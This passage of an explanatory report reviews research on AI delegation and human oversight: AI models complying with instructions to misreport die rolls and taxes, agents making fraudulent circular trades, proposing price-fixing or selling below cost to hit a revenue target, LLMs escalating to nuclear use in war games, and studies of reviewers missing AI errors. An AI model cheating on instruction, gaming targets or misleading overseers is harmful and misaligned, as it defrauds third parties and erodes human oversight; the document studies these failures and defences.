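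Some participants reported die rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it. Some of those who delegated wrote rules for the program, so they had to spell out any lie, such as reporting a six whenever the roll was a two. Others chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from, and a third group set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The results were very similar in two experiments, with 597 and 801 people.

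| How the participant reported | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose examples for training | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

One objection is that the researchers counted any setting other than full accuracy as cheating, though some participants may have seen profit as an ordinary goal. Relabeling the dial did not change the result, but the new labels still mentioned profit. Even if the objection is right, the finding matters for companies. A board that tells a system to "cut supply costs by 10%" is closer to setting the dial than to writing the rules, and it may get dishonest results without having decided to be dishonest.

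Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI model. About a quarter of the participants said they had asked for some cheating. In the die game, participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from AI models than from humans. In a second game, about declaring income for tax, they asked for slightly more from AI models.

Humans and AI models differed more in how often they obeyed instructions to cheat fully. Human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. AI models complied about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in the tax game. If one manager in four asked for full cheating, staff who complied 40% of the time would cheat in 10% of cases, and a model that complied 95% of the time would cheat in almost 24%. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old,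 and current ones may refuse more often. But a company that replaces its staff with an obedient system loses the protection of employees who refuse to cheat, and it may never have known it had that protection.

### Nuclear crises in simulation

An obedient or overaggressive AI adviser would be much more dangerous to a government than to an ordinary business. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues reported that most of the language models they tested in war games between invented countries tended to escalate, in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

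In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer test with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

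At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind aimed at the enemy's homeland. In roughly 650 decisions, the models never chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Their mildest action was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game sometimes replaces a player's action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident. Both times GPT-5.2 had chosen a less aggressive action, although one of these was already a campaign of nuclear strikes.

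Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. Still, an agent with a clean record in quiet months could behave differently at the end of a quarter, so anyone who grants authority based on an agent's record should check that it covers periods of pressure.

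The games do not show what a model would advise a real government, partly because the rules reward escalation. After each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could learn that conceding would lose them territory. In some scenarios, the models were also told that their opportunity might not come again. No one dies in the game, and a model may treat it as a contest to win. A real government would want advice on avoiding a war as well as winning one.

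Models advising on a single decision look more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what real countries should do in invented crises. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers. With threats included, the share ranged from 8% to 23%, depending on the model.

The results differ from Payne's partly because the two studies count differently. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). That is still only half of what Payne found, so the setting probably matters too.

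The advice was also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues put the same question to a model five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not others. A general who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. No human experts answered the same questions, so it is unclear whether the models are more aggressive or less consistent than people.

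Several governments have said that people will keep control of nuclear decisions. That would rule out a model launching a weapon, but a model's advice could still lead the person who decides to see a threat as normal.

### What improves conduct

Clear prohibitions can help a great deal. Sugiura and colleagues added one sentence to the revenue target, either warning that an external auditor would review every trade or stating that revenue without economic substance was fraud. Two GPT-6 Astra agents made inflated circular trades with each other in all three runs without the added sentence and in none with either version of it.

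The agents then tried to reach the target by selling real coffee below cost. Revenue fell by half to about $17,000, and a small profit became a loss of $2,000 to $4,000. Selling at a loss was legal and consistent with the instruction to ignore profit, but no sensible owner would want it. The prohibition stopped the fraud but left the flawed goal in place. A better goal might have avoided both problems, since the researchers saw no fraud when the agents only had to maximise profit.

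The wording of a prohibition also affects whether models follow it. Köbis and colleagues tested four models with a general reminder about fairness, a specific reminder that false reports are dishonest, and a direct ban on misreporting the rolls. Only the direct ban, placed at the end of the user's request, made honest reports the usual response in all four.

The evidence that newer training has helped is encouraging but mixed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every circular trade, whereas the older Claude Opus 4.6 proposed fixing prices in the vending test. But the two tests differed, and GPT-6 Astra is also a recent model. In the die game, GPT-4 responded well to every kind of reminder, while the three newer models mostly ignored every reminder except the direct ban.

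Mittal and colleagues found that failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures over 18 months. Agents may have become better at following instructions and plans, or the share may have fallen because other complaints increased. Complaints about wasted time and computing power made up a growing share of the total.

### What spending limits and approval rules would stop

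None of these studies tested a spending limit, but the behaviour they describe shows where one would help. One example is the manufacturer's purchasing agent, which has a limit of €2 million a day and a €10,000 threshold for approval.

| Conduct | Spending limit | Approval of large orders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering far too much | Caps the loss | Stops it if the reviewer notices |
| Circular trade at inflated prices | Stops it only if the trade exceeds the limit and the limit counts money owed | Stops it if the reviewer checks the price and sees both sales |
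| Proposing to fix prices | No effect | No effect |
| False claim in an email | No effect | No effect |
| Selling below cost to meet a target | No effect | No effect without a minimum price |
| Running without making progress | Caps the cost if it covers computing | No effect |

A circular trade could evade both rules. The proposed coffee trade gave each side 90 days to pay, so a limit on cash payments would not have caught it. The manufacturer's agent could swap €1 million of pumps with a rival in the same way. A person would have to approve the purchase, but might see only a large order from a known company. To recognise the fraud, the reviewer would also need to see the matching sale and a normal price for the goods. Software could flag any firm that both buys from the company and sells to it.

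Preventing price-fixing and false claims requires controls on messages, because an email costs nothing to send. Competition law can treat an agreement to fix prices as an offence even if nobody carries it out, so catching the agent when it changes its prices may be too late. The company could block messages to competitors, although this would also prevent lawful cooperation such as pooling orders. Software could insert figures into claims about payments directly from the bank records, which would prevent many honest mistakes as well as lies.

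Spending limits and approval rules do little to stop an AI system from cheating if whoever directs it wants it to cheat. A manager whose bonus depends on a revenue target that cannot be met honestly may have set that target and may also approve the system's trades. Someone who gains nothing from the target, such as an external auditor, then has to check the trades.

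## Whether human supervisors catch the errors

An auditor who checks an AI system's trades protects the company only if she stops the bad ones and lets the good ones through. Most rules on human oversight, including those for high-risk systems in the EU, are based on the assumption that a trained person with the power to step in will tell good decisions from bad and act accordingly. Organisations can delegate a great deal under supervision if that assumption is right. If it is wrong, a supervised system may be little safer than an unsupervised one, and people who want to give AI systems authority based on their track record have a reason to remove the supervisor. Reserving a decision for people does not avoid the problem, because a minister or director who takes advice from an AI system also has to notice when the advice is bad.

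### When review adds errors

The formula for the ambulance dispatchers works for any reviewer. If an AI system gets a share e of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share d of those errors but wrongly overturns a share f of the right decisions, the error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

If an insurer's system settles 1,000 claims and gets 4% of them wrong, a reviewer who corrects half of the 40 errors leaves 20. If she also overturns 3% of the 960 right decisions, she adds about 29 new errors, so her review raises the error rate from 4% to 4.88%. When the system gets 4% of claims wrong and she corrects half of those errors, her review lowers the error rate only if she overturns less than about 2.1% of the right decisions.

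The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. If each error she corrects would have cost €5,000 and each good decision she overturns costs €500, her corrections save the insurer €100,000 and her mistakes cost it about €14,400, not counting her salary. Review can therefore be worth having even when it increases the total number of errors, but an insurer needs to measure d and f to know whether it is.

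### People and AI in combination

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a supervisor does. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

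The result depended on who was better at the task. Adding AI improved on people's results by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better, but adding people worsened the AI's results by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one of the experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81% and the AI again scored 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know when to trust their own judgement. These results are a problem for supervision, because companies have most reason to delegate the decisions that AI makes better than their staff.

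In October 2026 the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the exercise in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read 420 newer papers, all on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of the two working alone, this time by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage, so some misreadings may remain. The comparison with the better performer is also a demanding test, because the researchers identified the better performer afterwards, while a company has to choose in advance.

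When people override an AI's advice, they are often wrong to do so. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and more than two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Richer ways of presenting the advice made people agree with the AI more often, but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

### Doctors who received wrong answers

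Researchers can measure automation bias directly by planting errors in an AI system's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82% to 46%, so even they missed over half of the errors. A hospital would be unlikely to buy a system that was wrong so often, so the figures may not apply to real clinics.

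In a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, training in AI did not prevent doctors from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment.

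Part of that gap probably comes from the good advice these doctors missed, because the other group received good advice on all six cases. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice made doctors perform worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, reports that wrong recommendations pushed their accuracy below the level they reached without AI.

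Doctors also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so those who had access to it gained very little of the possible benefit.

### Caseworkers, recruiters and executives

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about food stamps, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question and averaged 70%. The researchers had set the chatbots' accuracy at between 53% and 100%, but caseworkers whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate still got only 76% right.

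On the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, they still answered correctly 18.5% of the time after a wrong one (d) and answered wrongly 27.1% of the time after a right one (f). At those rates, a caseworker's review would improve on a chatbot's answers only if the chatbot was wrong more than 59% of the time. Real supervisors would probably do better, because the questions were unusually hard, the researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, and 37% of the caseworkers failed an attention check. Still, the caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and someone who cannot tell a good system from a bad one will struggle to choose which answers to override.

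Supervisors may also go along with a fault they know about. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality. Others had advice from one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The second group followed the advice as often as the first, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

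The participants may have had a financial reason. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and the discriminatory system was more accurate (about 91% against 85%). In follow-up discussions, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Better detection would not have helped, because they already knew about the fault.

Managers have similar trouble with persuasive advice. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 innovations either alone, with AI recommendations, or with AI recommendations and written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, they found that the reasons made evaluators rely on the AI more when the mental load was high. Asking an AI system to explain its recommendations may therefore lead reviewers to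 check them less.

In another experiment, nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead, then revised their forecasts after consulting either ChatGPT or their peers. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, found that ChatGPT's users became more confident and less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more accurate. Dataconomy (2025) reports that ChatGPT's users raised their forecasts by about $5.11 and the others lowered theirs. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because everyone forecast the same share in the same month, and a jump in the price would have favoured the higher forecasts.

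### Where people improved on the system

Supervision looks much better in a trial of child protection in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, they could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) found that hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with a score, in a sample of 4,681. The teams did not simply follow the score, and they investigated no more families overall.

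The law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how the algorithm would have done. They conclude that it would probably have done worse than the teams, though this estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries.

These social workers differed from the caseworkers in Los Angeles in several ways. They had information that the algorithm lacked, above all the details of the new allegation. They discussed each case with colleagues, and their mistakes could harm a real child. The algorithm also gave them a score rather than a decision to approve. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from transcripts of similar discussions that workers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. The trial is therefore better evidence for letting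 AI inform a decision than for letting it decide under human supervision.

People seem to be more careful when they do real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found automation bias with studies that did not. Many of the studies that found it used online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

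How people use the AI matters too. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people did better with an AI model even on questions the model could not solve alone, and linked such gains to asking it for more and checking its answers. A supervisor who can only click "approve" or "reject" cannot do this.

### Seconds at the wheel

A driver supervising a self-steering car may have the expertise to prevent a crash but no time to use it. Before Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, its system alerted the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, according to The Parliament Magazine. At 45 mph, a car travels about four metres in that time. The system had detected Herzberg more than five seconds earlier but did not alert the driver until nearly all of that time had passed.

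Drivers need much longer than that even when nothing is wrong. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control on a motorway without any emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels 60 to 800 metres. After taking the wheel, drivers still have to work out what the other cars are doing. The UN rules for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature, normally give the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. Ten seconds is too short for the slowest drivers in the study, so the car must be able to stop without them.

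At Level 2, the car may not alert the driver to an error, so she has to notice it herself. This becomes harder as the car improves. Suppose a car makes an error that the driver must correct once every 30,000 km, and she drives 15,000 km a year. She has to watch the road for two years, on average, to catch one error, and she has had no recent practice when it happens. If the manufacturer halves the error rate, the average wait grows to four years. If she then catches a third of the errors instead of two thirds, she misses as many as before.

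### A board that sees only the system's evidence

The directors reviewing the manufacturer's plan for a €60 million pump plant have weeks rather than seconds to find errors, but they have nothing to check the plan against, because the same system wrote it, made the forecasts behind it and chose which alternatives to mention. They can find contradictions in the plan, but a consistent plan will look sound to them even if it rests on a bad forecast.

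Suppose that out of ten faulty plans, two contain contradictions or arithmetic mistakes, five rest on a bad forecast and three leave out a better option. If the board catches 80% of the first kind, 10% of the second and none of the third, d is only 21%. Even if the board read carefully enough to catch every contradiction and arithmetic mistake, d would rise only to 25%. If an analyst with separate data helped the board catch half of the bad forecasts and 30% of the missing options, d would rise to 50%.

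Directors also have no correct answer to check the system's advice against when they decide. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises this problem for the people who supervise hiring systems under EU law, since deciding whether a shortlist is fair takes legal judgement, not just a comparison with the right answer. For the pump plant, the answer comes in the fourth year. This delay stops directors from learning when to trust the system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of better results where participants were told how their decisions had turned out.

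No trial has measured how often real boards catch errors in AI-written plans. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) rightly cautions that average results from experiments do not show how a particular executive team will perform. A board with long experience of the pump business may resemble the social workers more than the caseworkers, if it has its own information and uses it.

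### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Five remedies come up often, and they suit the two cases differently.

| Remedy | For a driver | For a board |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the AI's answer | Impossible while the car is steering | Write down a forecast and the main options before opening the plan |
| Get an independent second analysis | A separate braking system with its own sensors | An analyst who starts from the raw data |
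| Plant errors | Simulated failures in a training car | Flawed proposals among the real ones |
| Give each reviewer fewer cases | Shorter spells of supervision | Fewer plans, with more time for each |
| Train the reviewer | Practice in taking over | Practice on old plans whose results are known |

Experiments support judging first. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research, people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. But they may also stick to their own wrong answers, which would raise f along with d. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification, saw an AI system's suggestion and could then change their answer. The researchers classed 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other as automation bias. Those rates are low, but everyone answered first,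 so the experiment cannot show how much the order helped. Judging first also means that the reviewer does the whole task again, so the organisation loses most of the time it hoped to save.

The best recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested 72 doctors on six cases. They received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and in three cases the advice contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing how three models from other families rated each piece of advice. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw both aids, the trial cannot show which one worked.

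The trial may overstate how much the traffic light helps. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's advice themselves, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Models often share real errors, as the high correlations between forecasts from different vendors' models showed. A board that asks a second model to check its plan should therefore expect less protection than these doctors had. An analyst with different data would probably add more protection than a second model.

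Planted errors are better established as a way to measure reviewers' performance than as a way to improve it. The trials with doctors used them to measure automation bias, and did not test whether they make reviewers more careful. The insurer could plant 100 bad settlements, and if its reviewer caught 60, it would know that d was probably between 50% and 70%. Measuring f takes more work. If she overturns 1.5% of right decisions, someone would have to recheck about 1,700 of those decisions to be confident that the true rate was below the 2.1% break-even point. An insurer can do that in a few months, but a board makes too few decisions to do it.

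Lighter workloads would plausibly help reviewers catch more errors, but the evidence is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If checking one case takes time from others in a queue, reviewers have the same reason to let errors pass. None of these studies randomly assigned some reviewers fewer cases than others. Such a trial would be cheap and useful for any company with a reviewing team.

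Short courses about AI have the weakest record. The doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training, though without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell how much the training helped. McGlauflin (2023) reports that Boston Consulting Group consultants who had a 30-minute introduction to ChatGPT did worse on a business problem than those who had none, apparently because it made them overconfident. Judging by the experienced radiologists, knowing the task seems to help more than knowing about AI. Such expertise takes years to build, and delegating the work to AI may erode it.

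### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, draws a harsher conclusion from evidence of this kind. He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found that people cannot do what the policies ask, so the policies make it easier to adopt faulty systems. An agency that buys a dubious risk score can tell its critics that an official makes the final decision. The public feels safer than it is, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

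Green would move the burden from the individual official to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight the agency relies on works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. Under this rule, an agency using the food stamp chatbot could not count caseworkers as a safeguard until someone had tested whether they caught the chatbot's errors.

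EU bodies have accepted part of the criticism. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study of recruiters and bankers that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warned in September 2025 of flawed assumptions about human oversight. The EU's AI Act still relies on such oversight for high-risk systems, alongside other duties such as testing.

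Defenders of oversight mostly accept the evidence but dispute the remedy. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* agrees that the AI Act rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgement, but considers oversight a necessary safeguard. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that whether oversight reduces risk depends on the design of the system, the person in charge and the conditions they work in. All three can be improved. The child protection trial supports this argument because its social workers did what Green says people cannot do, although they were not approving an algorithm's decisions.

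Removing a weak check can also be worse than keeping it. If an agency dropped its reviewers and kept the faulty algorithm, nobody would catch even the 18.5% of errors that the caseworkers caught. Green's proposal avoids this only if agencies actually have to prove their case first. Under the formula, removing reviewers can be better when the algorithm is good, because they may then do more harm than they prevent.

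The two sides could agree on testing. While the EU was still drafting the AI Act, The Parliament Magazine published a call for the Act to require tests of human oversight. Such a test would measure d and f with the actual reviewers, at their normal workload, before the organisation could count those reviewers as a protection. This is feasible for insurance claims or food stamps. For a strategic plan, the only feasible tests are of smaller things, such as whether directors notice a deliberately falsified forecast.
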